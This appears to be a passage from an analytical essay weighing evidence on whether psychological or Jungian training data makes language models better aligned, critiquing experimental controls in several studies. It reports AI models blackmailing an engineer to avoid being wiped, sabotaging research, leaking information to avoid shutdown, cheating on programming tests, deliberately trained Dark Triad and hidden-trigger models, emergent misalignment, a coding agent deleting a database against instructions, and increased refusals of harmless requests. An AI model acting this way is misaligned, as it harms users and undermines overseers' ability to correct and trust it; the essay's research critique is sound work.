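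*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing a subject from the training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about it. This result came from removing individual tokens, and removing whole documents worked less well. The researchers think the model learns to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether a text is toxic. The finding counts against any general rule that a model must know a danger well before it can refuse questions about it. For text about AIs, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding examples of good behaviour helped more than filtering out examples of bad behaviour.

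A Jungian can accept the results on biology, because the shadow consists of a person's rejected tendencies, not dangerous facts. But the distinction between tendencies and facts doesn't come from Jung, and it explains the results equally well without his theory.

### Can any prediction separate Jung from the rest?

Most of the LessWrong author's predictions would not favour Jung's theory even if they came true. Maini and colleagues already made models more resistant to attack with rewritten pages and warning tags, without using Jung. The predicted activations would not favour Jung either. A model learns to predict what usually comes next, so if a correction regularly follows harmful reasoning, the harmful reasoning should start to activate the correction. A standard safety notice after each harmful passage could have the same effect.

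Jung's view that people have to recognise their own dark traits, instead of projecting them onto others, suggests a better test. A researcher could write two sets of stories with the same harmful reasoning and the same correction. In one set, an AI catches the reasoning in itself, and in the other, it catches the reasoning in another AI. If the benefit comes from seeing harmful reasoning together with its correction, both sets should work about equally well. If Jung's view applies, the first set should work better.

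If the first set won, Jung's theory might not be the reason, because stories about an AI's own conduct bear more directly on the assistant's persona. A loss would be more informative, because it would count against the Jungian account. It might also mean that a model trained on a narrator who feels drawn to harm learns the same attraction.

Jungians might also predict that harmful behaviour will resurface if developers hide it instead of integrating it. Another forum writer has similarly argued that stronger suppression makes a model's failures more covert. The misaligned answers about fishing trips appeared because the question resembled the poisonous recipes, as ordinary learning from context predicts, so they don't specifically support the Jungian prediction. In the experiment with the invented token, Africa and Holmes deliberately hid the behaviour. An automated search with full access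 to the weights then failed to bring it back in Qwen, though it partly succeeded in two other models.

Results would support Jung's theory only if the hidden behaviour appeared in situations unlike the training examples, and appeared less in a model that had also trained on accounts of recognising that behaviour. None of these experiments included such a model.

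## Anthropic's stories about an AI with good mental health

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried psychological stories on far larger models than de Guzman's GPT-2. In May 2026 its researchers reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that they had trained models on about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good mental health. The models then misbehaved less in tests that gave them a chance to blackmail someone. The long post covers several kinds of training data and describes these stories in a few paragraphs.

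The AI in the stories sets healthy boundaries, manages self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. A cognitive behavioural therapist would recognise these skills, and none of them depends on the concepts of the shadow or the archetype. The framework is a general picture of psychological health, and Kutasov and colleagues name no school or theorist behind it. This makes it harder to say what a story must leave out to avoid using the framework.

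### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in invented situations where misbehaving would help them reach a goal. In the best-known one, a model handles email for an organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept the decision, object to it through proper channels, or threaten to expose the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

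Two other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call scenarios like these honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. The misalignment rate is the share of attempts in which it does.

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats with a user, but in the honeypots the model acts on its own with tools such as email. They argue that in this unfamiliar setting the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way an AI in science fiction might. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the research more often when the research scenario gave the AI another name than when it called the AI Claude.

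If this explanation is right, developers can improve a model's behaviour by changing how it predicts AI characters in general will behave. Training it on many stories about well-behaved AIs should do that, whether or not the writers know any psychology.

### From constitution stories to mental-health stories

The researchers start with a base model, which has only been pretrained. They train it on the stories through synthetic document fine-tuning, then fine-tune it on a small set of ordinary chats so that it can answer as an assistant. In some experiments they add reinforcement learning at the end.

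Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, a long document on how Claude should think and behave. For the first stories, the researchers gave the constitution to a base model and had the model write fiction about an AI that follows it. These stories had no psychological theme. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly lowered the misalignment rate on the honeypots, though none of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios.

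Another advantage of fiction, according to Kutasov and colleagues, is that a narrator can describe why a character acts and what goes on in its mind. The mental-health stories do this through inner monologue or descriptions of the character's emotions, which show how the AI ought to experience the situation. The stories total about 30 million tokens, at roughly 2,500 per story, and many are about nothing more dramatic than a hard conversation with a user.

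The researchers chose mental health because a model's knowledge of personas is "heavily informed by human psychology". If a model learns from fiction that calm people rarely lash out, and then learns that the assistant takes criticism calmly, it may predict that the assistant will behave decently when somebody threatens to delete it. The researchers hope the persona will generalise the way a healthy human mind does.

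The argument is plausible, but human psychology could also support the opposite prediction. Most people would consider it healthy to resist being killed, and a character who is good at setting boundaries might object to being wiped. The stories could therefore have made things worse, so the experiment was worth running.

When the researchers added the mental-health stories to their earlier datasets, blackmail and other misbehaviour in the honeypots fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A model that had misbehaved 20% of the time would then misbehave about 7% to 15% of the time.

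### Which comparisons use equal amounts of data

Several other results in the same post are larger, and readers could easily credit them to the mental-health stories by mistake. The best known is a fall in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs.

| What the researchers compared | Result | Equal amounts of data? |
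|---|---|---|
| 14 million tokens of constitution stories, or none | Significantly less misalignment | No |
| Constitutional documents and stories, or none | Blackmail 19%, against 65% | No |
| Earlier datasets with or without the mental-health stories | 1.3 to 3 times less misalignment | No, about 30 million tokens more |
| Honeypot transcripts with or without reasoning about ethics | Misalignment about 3%, against 15% | Yes, in a repeat of some measurements with 8,000 transcripts each |
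| 3 million tokens of advice, or about 85 million of honeypot transcripts | About 1% for both | No, but the smaller dataset did as well |

The honeypot transcripts show a model resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them lowered its average misalignment rate across the three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to think carefully and oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The model in these transcripts made the same choices but reasoned more about its values, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. To check whether the number of transcripts explained the difference, the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each and got similar results. The transcripts with more reasoning may still have been longer, so the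 datasets may have differed in their number of tokens.

In the advice dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number and helps the engineer think through the risks. After training on 3 million tokens of such conversations, the model did as well on the honeypots as it had after training on 28 times as much honeypot data, and it did better on a broader automated test of alignment. The amounts of data are unequal here too, but this makes the result more impressive because the advice dataset was the smaller one.

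The researchers also took the advice pipeline apart:

1. Claude divides the constitution into sections.
2. It invents a situation in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafts the user's request.
4. It reviews the draft and makes it more realistic.
5. It answers the request, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. It rewrites the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

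Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%. This ablation is the most informative experiment in the post because it changes only one step of the recipe. But it can't separate the benefit of consulting the constitution from the benefit of writing a second draft, which might improve an answer even without the constitution.

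Two further comparisons were fairly well matched. When the researchers turned documents about the constitution into chats with the same content, models trained on the documents recalled it better than models trained on the chats. When they added descriptions of tools to safety exercises used in reinforcement learning, without changing what the user asked for, the models improved on the honeypots somewhat faster.

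The mental-health stories had no such matched control. Their effect could therefore come from 30 million more tokens of training on any material about good AIs. The post contains enough information for a rough estimate of how much that would achieve. A mixed set of more than 300 million tokens, mostly documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25%, or by a factor of about 2.4. Thirty million tokens are a tenth of that. If each tenth reduced the rate by the same factor f, then:

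f¹⁰ = 2.4, so f ≈ 1.09

By this estimate, another 30 million tokens of the usual documents would have reduced blackmail by a factor of about 1.1, which is less than the smallest improvement from the mental-health stories. The estimate is crude because the first few million tokens may have a much larger effect than the last few million, and stories may work better per token than essays about a constitution. But it suggests that something about the stories mattered besides the extra volume.

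### The missing arm

Kutasov and colleagues believe that the stories' focus on psychological health is important for the effect, but acknowledge that "any set of stories portraying AI as kind and ethical" may be sufficient. They are uncertain what such stories need in order to work, and hope to investigate further.

A story about an AI with healthy boundaries also shows an AI that treats people well, so the experiment changed both at once. The researchers' explanation of the blackmail favours the simpler reading, that the good behaviour explains the improvement, since a model that has learned bad expectations from science fiction needs better fiction, but not necessarily fiction about self-criticism. The constitution stories had also lowered the misalignment rate without a mental-health theme. But the mental-health stories improved results further when added to datasets that already contained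 stories about good AIs. The result gives some support to the content claim and leaves the framework claim open.

The researchers could decide between the two readings by adding one more arm to the experiment. They would train the same base model on the same earlier datasets, but replace the 30 million tokens of mental-health stories with as many tokens of stories about an equally kind and ethical AI that never practises a psychological skill.

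Suppose a user is furious because the AI's code has cost her a day's work. In the mental-health version, the AI notices an urge to apologise over and over, reminds itself that one mistake does not make it worthless, and fixes the code. In the other version, the AI thinks about how frustrating the day must have been for her, works out what went wrong, and fixes the code. Both AIs are honest and considerate, and both stories contain the same amount of inner monologue, but only the first is about managing one's own mind. The second version must keep the monologue because monologue alone might be what makes the stories effective, just as reasoning about ethics seems to have been what made the honeypot transcripts effective.

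If both sets of stories reduced blackmail equally, the psychology would be unnecessary. If the mental-health stories reduced it further, by more than the chance variation between training runs, that would be the first good evidence for the framework claim from a model close to production. Anthropic could have run an easier version with material it already had, by generating another 30 million tokens of constitution stories. *Alignment Pretraining* and a midtraining test by OpenAI used texts about good AIs without psychology, but neither compared them with mental-health stories.

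The safety record of the released models can't settle the question. When Anthropic published its shorter account, which omits the mental-health stories, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of fiction. For Opus 4.5 and later models, it applied the post's techniques along with many other changes, and Kutasov and colleagues do not say whether the mental-health stories were among them.

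As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed no follow-up that included the missing arm. Its newest entry that month describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so the broader problem remained.

### A neutral control, but only in the prompt

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) did include neutral texts for comparison. The researchers gave GPT-4 20 items from a psychological questionnaire that measures how anxious a person feels at the moment. The model rated each statement, such as "I am tense", from 1 to 4, so the total can range from 20 to 80.

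Without any other text, GPT-4 scored 30.8, which would count as little or no anxiety in a person. The researchers then placed a first-person account, about 300 words long, of a traumatic experience before each item. Across five such accounts, including a car accident and a military ambush, the average score rose to 67.8. When they added a relaxation exercise after the account, the average fell to 44.4, still well above the original score.

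As controls, the researchers replaced the traumatic account with a text about two-chamber legislatures, and the relaxation exercise with a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual. The text on legislatures raised the score less than any of the traumatic accounts, and the manual lowered it less than any of the exercises. The emotional content therefore affected the score beyond any effect of adding 300 words.

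These controls support that conclusion, but they do not show that mindfulness, the method behind the exercises, was responsible. A vacuum cleaner manual differs from a relaxation exercise in almost every way, so a better control would be a pleasant description of a beach holiday with no therapeutic technique in it. The differences among the exercises also give the clinical theory little support. A version that GPT-4 wrote for chatbots lowered the average to 35.6, while the basic version, modelled on a programme for traumatised veterans, lowered it only to 43.4.

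The larger obstacle to using this study as evidence about training data is that the researchers never trained anything. Let θ stand for the model's weights, and θ′ for its weights after training on a text. The two effects are:

prompt effect = p_θ(answer | text, question) − p_θ(answer | question)

training effect = p_θ′(answer | question) − p_θ(answer | question)

In the first line, the weights stay the same and the text is in front of the model when it answers. After a page about terror, "very much so" is a likely continuation of "I am tense", as it would be in a novel. If the text is removed, the score returns to 30.8. In the second line, the text is gone when the model answers, so it can affect the answer only through what training left in the weights. Mathematically, the two effects need not have the same size or even the same direction. The researchers present their method as an alternative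 to training. One of them, Tobias Spiller, recommends it in a University of Zurich news release as a way to avoid "extensive retraining of the models".

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case in which much the same message worked in a prompt but failed as training text. They rewarded a model with 70 billion weights for passing programming tests that it could cheat on, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Learning to cheat led to emergent misalignment, except when they used inoculation prompts that described cheating as acceptable. In another arm, they first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents with much the same message. The model then expressed the new view and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misalignment from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen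 neither the documents nor the inoculation prompts.

Jose and Stastny found that documents linking cheating to particular ethical views produced cheating models with those views. But they conclude that documents can give a model a new association more reliably than they can overwrite an old one. This may be a problem for the mental-health stories, which are partly meant to overwrite what a model has learned from science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. They say they do not expect their methods to prevent cheating when the training rewards it.

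### Can a model learn from a character's inner life?

The mental-health stories depend on the idea that a model can pick up an attitude from narration and carry it over to the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides evidence for this from a matched experiment. One model wrote dialogues in which a helper assists somebody with a spreadsheet or comforts them after a loss, and a second model added narration. In one version, the helper's body language suggested a liking for spreadsheets and a dislike of emotional support. In another it suggested the reverse, and in a third it suggested neither. The helper gave good advice in every version and never mentioned a preference.

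After training on 4,000 stories of one kind, the assistant had to choose between tasks.

| Narration in the stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films or books |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The averages come from four training runs for each kind of story. The neutral stories matched the others in length, subject and advice, so the difference came from the narrated attitude. A model can therefore learn an unspoken attitude from fiction, even when the characters are human. But a preference for spreadsheets is very different from emotional stability, and choosing a task in a questionnaire is easier than declining to blackmail someone.

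The same researchers found that the assistant learns more from characters who resemble it. In one experiment, it adopted a helpful character's odd habit in about 50% of conversations, compared with about 10% for a dismissive character's. Even an irrelevant detail like university merchandise had an effect. The assistant adopted the habits of helpers with mugs and sweatshirts from famous universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious ones. The AI in the missing comparison stories would therefore have to be just as competent and polite as the AI in the mental-health stories. Otherwise, the model might learn less from the comparison stories for reasons unrelated to psychology.

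Comparing a trained model only with an untrained one can be misleading. Before this training, GPT-4.1 preferred charities that protect future generations 16.3% of the time. After training on stories in which characters argued for both sides and neither side was linked to better universities, it preferred them 69.2% of the time.

### The closest later experiment

In *Constitutional adapters* (September 2026), Lowet and Kurzeja adapted Anthropic's recipe and added a matched control. They had Claude Opus 5 write two sets of about 18,000 documents (45 million tokens) each. Both sets combined stories about an AI character with conversations in which an assistant gives difficult advice. Claude based one set on the constitution and the other on an invented handbook about careful work, which contained nothing about values. The rest of the procedure was nearly identical.

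The researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, rather than retraining whole models. They worked mainly with a model of 4 billion weights and used three random seeds. Adapters trained on the constitution made the model better at resisting jailbreaks, while those trained on the handbook made it worse. In attacks that lasted several turns, the constitution adapters raised the defence rate by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter, to remove whatever the two had in common, raised the gain to about 30 points. Both versions also reduced misbehaviour in tests where the model could leak embarrassing information to avoid being shut down. However, the subtracted version increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

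This is good evidence that the values in the texts mattered, at least for small models, because tidy, realistic texts about a diligent AI were not enough. It also shows that a control without values isn't necessarily neutral. The handbook adapters made the model more compliant with both harmless and harmful requests, so part of the gap between the two sets comes from the control making the model worse. If Anthropic had compared its mental-health stories with stories about an AI that is merely careful at work, the psychology could have looked more effective than it was.

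Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment doesn't answer the question that Kutasov and colleagues left open, because it included no mental-health stories. But their constitution set could serve as the kind and ethical alternative. Someone could use the same procedure to write another 45 million tokens from a short guide to psychological health and compare the two sets. It would be best to leave out the advice conversations, since 3 million tokens of those were enough to lower Anthropic's misalignment rate to about 1%, and they could hide any difference between the stories.

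## Personality questionnaires as training data, and what models represent of archetypes

Trait psychologists describe people by their positions on a few lasting dimensions, such as how sociable or careful they are, and measure each dimension with a questionnaire that other researchers can reuse. Trait psychology is not depth psychology, since it doesn't require an unconscious or inherited images, but it makes a useful comparison. Someone who writes stories about an AI with good mental health, or about one that integrates its shadow, has to decide what those ideas include, whereas a questionnaire settles in advance what counts as the trait. Reversing the answers also gives a closely matched control.

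The Dark Triad consists of three such traits: narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsive antisocial behaviour). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave language models these traits to study how misbehaviour arises. De Guzman and Anthropic wanted to make models better, but their work raises the same question of whether the theory matters.

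### Training on 36 questionnaire items

The researchers first recruited 318 adults online, who filled in a 27-item questionnaire called the Short Dark Triad and another on empathy. Of these, 277 also completed all the behavioural tasks, which included moral dilemmas, gambling games and a game in which a player can earn more by lying.

The researchers turned older questionnaires into training data for the models. Each example pairs a question about how the model would respond to a statement with the answer "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever gives the higher score on the trait. The Machiavellian dataset had 36 items, the narcissistic one 40 and the psychopathic one 64. OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the psychopathic items for its own models. The researchers reworded some items so that half the answers were "strongly agree", which prevented the models from scoring high just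 by learning to agree.

They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, making eight versions of each: one per trait, one for all three traits combined, and four "light" counterparts trained on the same items with the opposite answers.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts harm that brings little benefit | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
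| Accepts harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

The training data contained no dilemmas or lying game, so the models had learned more than answers to particular items. But the tests also asked for short, fixed answers, and a model that picks the selfish option in a questionnaire might not be able to manipulate a user over a long conversation. Lulla and colleagues also acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had become bad at following other instructions.

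The light models are the best feature of the design because their training data had the same statements, format and length as the dark models' data. They scored lower on the Short Dark Triad than the models without fine-tuning. The difference between the dark and light models must therefore come from the answers, which is good evidence for the content claim.

Testing the framework claim would require another arm. A novelist who had never heard of the Dark Triad could write 36 statements that a villain would agree with, such as "I would let a friend take the blame for me." If training on these had the same effect, the decades of work on the questionnaires would have contributed nothing to the result. A neutral arm, with extreme opinions about gardening, would also help, because training on any blunt one-line answers might weaken a model's earlier safety training.

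### Three traits or one villain?

If the theory's distinctions mattered, training on narcissism should mainly raise narcissism, and so on. The paper gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and subtracting the scores without fine-tuning gives these changes:

| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellian items | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissistic items | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
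| Psychopathic items | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

Training on each dataset raised every trait, and psychopathy rose most in every row, partly because it started lowest. The Machiavellian items raised psychopathy more than the psychopathic items did. Narcissism did rise more after training on narcissistic items than on the other datasets, which suggests a little specificity, but the models seem mostly to have learned to play a generally bad character.

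Lulla and colleagues emphasise how closely the models matched people. The narcissistic models, for example, told the most lies and rated themselves as better at reading emotions, and both were associated with narcissism in the human sample. But the human side of this comparison is weak. The researchers tested how well the behavioural measures and other scores predicted each trait in participants whose data had not been used to fit the statistical model. The predictions explained about 54% of the variation in psychopathy, but the figure for narcissism was −9%, which means that guessing the average for everyone would have worked better.

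They also describe affective dissonance, which includes taking pleasure in other people's suffering, as the central link between the three traits. But in their own analysis of the questionnaires, lack of sympathy (1.21) and psychopathy both ranked higher in centrality than affective dissonance (1.00).

Even a close match would have a simple explanation, because the models' pretraining text probably included psychology textbooks and many articles about narcissists.

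Prompts alone can produce similar shifts. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) based their prompts on the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits. When told to answer as someone "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy", GPT-4.1 did worse on tests of ethics and truthfulness. It also did worse on a test of general knowledge, so part of the drop in safety may just be careless answering.

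### Bad behaviour from insecure code

Emergent misalignment shows that training data can change a model's character without mentioning character. Jan Betley and his colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered it by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by code that hackers could exploit. The data contained no warning that the code was unsafe.

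The researchers asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and it answered 15. When asked about its alignment with human values, it answered 40. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but some of its answers to harmless questions were surprising. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, for example, the model suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze.

After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without this training, it almost never gave such answers. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so the insecure code did more than remove the tendency to refuse. Training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also produced villainous answers. Other researchers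 later got misaligned answers about 40% of the time after training on bad medical or financial advice.

The broad effect of training on Dark Triad content is not by itself evidence that psychological content has unusually broad effects, because training on insecure code also had a broad effect. The same caution applies to Anthropic's mental-health stories, whose benefits also reached far beyond the situations in the stories.

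### Separating the code from its purpose

Betley's team also tested what about the code mattered. They changed the requests so that the assistant still wrote insecure code but had a good reason to, and called this dataset *educational insecure*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces an example in which the user is validating a security scanner and explains that the code should contain vulnerabilities, "for legitimate purposes only".

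| The user asks for | The assistant writes | Broad misalignment on standard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Insecure code | Almost none |

The first two rows show that the flaws in the code mattered, because training on code in general had no such effect, but the last two show that the flaws alone were not enough. An assistant that slips a vulnerability into a beginner's program is careless or malicious, while one that supplies a vulnerability on request is helpful. The model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would write each answer.

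The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest a second explanation for the third row, which is that the model learned to misbehave only when a user states such a purpose.

Bad intent can't easily explain every case either. Tan and colleagues trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became misaligned. A control model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow treats the odd answers as malicious. It could also have learned to imitate eccentric characters in fiction, who sometimes say alarming things.

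### Does the model become a different person?

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment as the activation of an evil persona. OpenAI's researchers, for example, found that insecure code strengthened activity inside the model associated with a "misaligned persona". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this makes the change sound too uniform. They tested how far the bad behaviour spreads from the training data, measuring distance in the model's activations before the harmful training:

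distance = 1 − cos(q, c)

Here q is the vector of activations for a test question and c is the average vector for the training questions. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the model's answer tended to be after training. The average correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that gave the best result.

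Models that had only been told to be evil showed no such pattern on average, with a mean correlation of −0.08. But correlations across the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one of them the evil prompt produced as strong a pattern as the training did. The results show that an evil persona is too simple an explanation, but they don't rule out that the training changes the persona more for some questions than for others.

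Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in other formats. For instance, they turned a question about favourite music into a request for a Python function that returns the favourite kind of music. Changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Some of this drop may come from the rewriting itself, because the rate also fell when they turned insecure code into advice, the format they expected to be more harmful. Either way, researchers comparing Jungian stories with plain ones need to match their format closely, or they may mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the Jungian content.

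### Looking for archetypes in an embedding model

A Jungian might object that controls of this kind overlook how models already represent stories. If models already organise stories around archetypes, archetypal training data would build on that structure. Breen (2026), in *The Mathematical Collective Unconscious*, looked for this structure in one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turns a text into a vector of 1,536 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

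Breen wrote one-sentence definitions of the Hero, the Mentor, the Shadow and the Trickster and converted them into vectors. GPT-4o then wrote 250 short texts for each archetype. Since every vector has length 1, the similarity between a text s and a definition a is just their dot product:

similarity = s · a

Assigning each text to the most similar definition gave the right archetype 79.2% of the time in English, 78.5% in Mandarin and 44.3% in Hindi. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

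But GPT-4o was asked to write heroes and tricksters, and it can write recognisable ones. On 311 passages about characters in published fiction, mostly from study guides, accuracy fell to 31.2%. Breen compares this with 25% for guessing, but the groups were unequal in size, and labelling every passage "Mentor" would have scored 32.2% (100 out of 311). Breen then refined the definition of the Shadow, adjusted the vectors and used 229 passages. Accuracy rose to 35.8%, but labelling everything "Mentor" would have scored 43.7%. In the first test, the method recognised only 8 of the 100 Shadow passages and labelled 52 as Trickster, partly because Breen had labelled bystanders as well as villains as Shadows.

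Breen also sorted 20,683 dream reports and 16,444 paragraphs from fairy tales. The method classified 48% of the dreams as Tricksters or Shadows, which Breen links to Jung's view of the unconscious. However, there were no correct answers to check against, and the method assigns every text to a category whether or not any of them fits, so it would also have sorted the dreams into categories unrelated to archetypes, such as occupations.

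### Would other categories have worked as well?

The sorting of GPT-4o's texts would support Jung's theory only if his categories did better than others. Breen included a few texts without archetypes, such as one about an accountant. When Breen added unrelated text to each short narrative, the accountant's vector moved further (0.456) than those for the four archetypes (0.217 to 0.291). Breen interprets this as a sign that archetypes are unusually stable. But each figure comes from a single narrative combined with 500 pieces of unrelated text, so it may reflect that narrative's wording or length. In a similar test on published fiction, the vectors for bystanders were as stable as those for archetypes.

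A set of four rival categories would be a better test than an accountant alone. GPT-4o could write 250 texts each about a detective, a nurse, a farmer and a thief. The same method would almost certainly sort them well, because embedding models are built to place texts about similar things close together. Breen could test whether Jung's categories are special by repeating this with hundreds of randomly chosen sets of four characters. If half of those sets separated as cleanly as the Hero, Mentor, Shadow and Trickster, the separation would reflect how embedding models work and would not be evidence about archetypes.

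Another of Breen's tests counts against the claim that the regions depend on plot. Breen shuffled the words in story summaries and measured the gap between the best-matching archetype and the runner-up. The gap grew from 0.007 to 0.089, when it should have shrunk if the match depended on the story's structure. Breen correctly concludes that sentence structure shapes the geometry, but the vocabulary alone was evidently enough to pick out an archetype, and by a wider margin.

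*Archetypometrics* also offers some evidence about which categories emerge when nobody chooses them beforehand. It maps fictional characters using more than 72 million ratings of 2,000 characters on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "wild" and "tame". A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the few directions along which the characters differ most. The main three run from Fool to Hero, Angel to Demon and Traditionalist to Adventurer. The Hero is among them, and the Demon has something in common with the Shadow, but neither the Mentor nor the Trickster has an axis. The ratings therefore have a structure, but it doesn't clearly match Jung's archetypes.

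### Models that rate themselves

Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, placed 22 language models on the same map. Each model rated itself from 0 to 100 on all 464 pairs, one at a time. The researchers then converted its ratings into positions on six axes:

y = Uᵀx

Here x holds the model's 464 ratings, centred on zero, and U holds the six directions derived from the fictional characters. A model whose self-ratings resemble a typical hero's is placed near the heroes.

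Most of the commercial models described themselves as heroic and angelic. GPT-5's closest matches included Data, the android from *Star Trek*. It also rated itself as clean and punctual, though these traits don't clearly apply to a program. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, leaned towards the Fool and the Demon and resembled Macbeth. The relationships among the commercial models' ratings were also closer to those for fictional characters, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87, compared with less than 0.5 for the open models.

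The paper attributes this difference to deeper alignment training, but it gives two accounts of the procedure. In one, all models ran with the same amount of randomness, and in the other, the commercial models ran with none. If the second is right, the open models' ratings may look less coherent partly because they contained more random variation.

Prama and colleagues compared the models' self-ratings with the behavioural failures mentioned in their title. They took those failures from news reports, lawsuits and earlier research, and did not test the models' behaviour themselves. For example, lawyers had submitted court cases that ChatGPT invented, and a coding agent running on Claude had deleted a company's database in nine seconds despite instructions not to take destructive steps. These cases show that a model can call itself careful and act recklessly, but finding out whether models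 with a more heroic profile fail less often would require giving all 22 models the same behavioural tests.

Self-ratings are therefore a poor way to check whether psychological training worked. A model trained on shadow integration may well describe itself as integrated, just as GPT-2 learned to call itself "Aligned AI".

### Turning up Dark Triad features

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) went beyond self-description by directly changing a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They steered the model by strengthening chosen features.

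The researchers chose features for Llama-3.3-70B in two ways. First, they had the model respond to 140 Dark Triad items twice, once as a manipulator and once as a kind person. They picked three features whose activity differed most between the roles, with labels such as "Manipulation and control". Second, they searched the feature labels for words like "narcissistic" and picked three other features.

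| Condition | Self-rated Dark Triad (1 to 5) | Dark choices in new situations (1 to 5) | Accepts harm that brings little benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% |
| Features chosen by contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% |
| Features chosen by label | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% |
| Contrast features turned down | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% |
| Told to be Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% |

Berg and Lulla conclude that the features chosen by label changed only what the model said about itself. The second column supports this, but the third does not, because those features also more than doubled the model's acceptance of harm. Turning down the contrast features, which should have made the model kinder, also doubled its acceptance of harm. If changing features in either direction makes the answers worse, some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model, regardless of which features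 are changed. Strengthening a few random features would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

The paper gives the increase in dark choices as an effect size of 10.62, which sounds enormous, since psychologists usually call 0.8 large. An effect size divides the difference by the typical variation:

(2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The denominator here reflects differences between five runs of the same model on the same questions, which are tiny, whereas in a study of people it would reflect differences between individuals. The effect itself is about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

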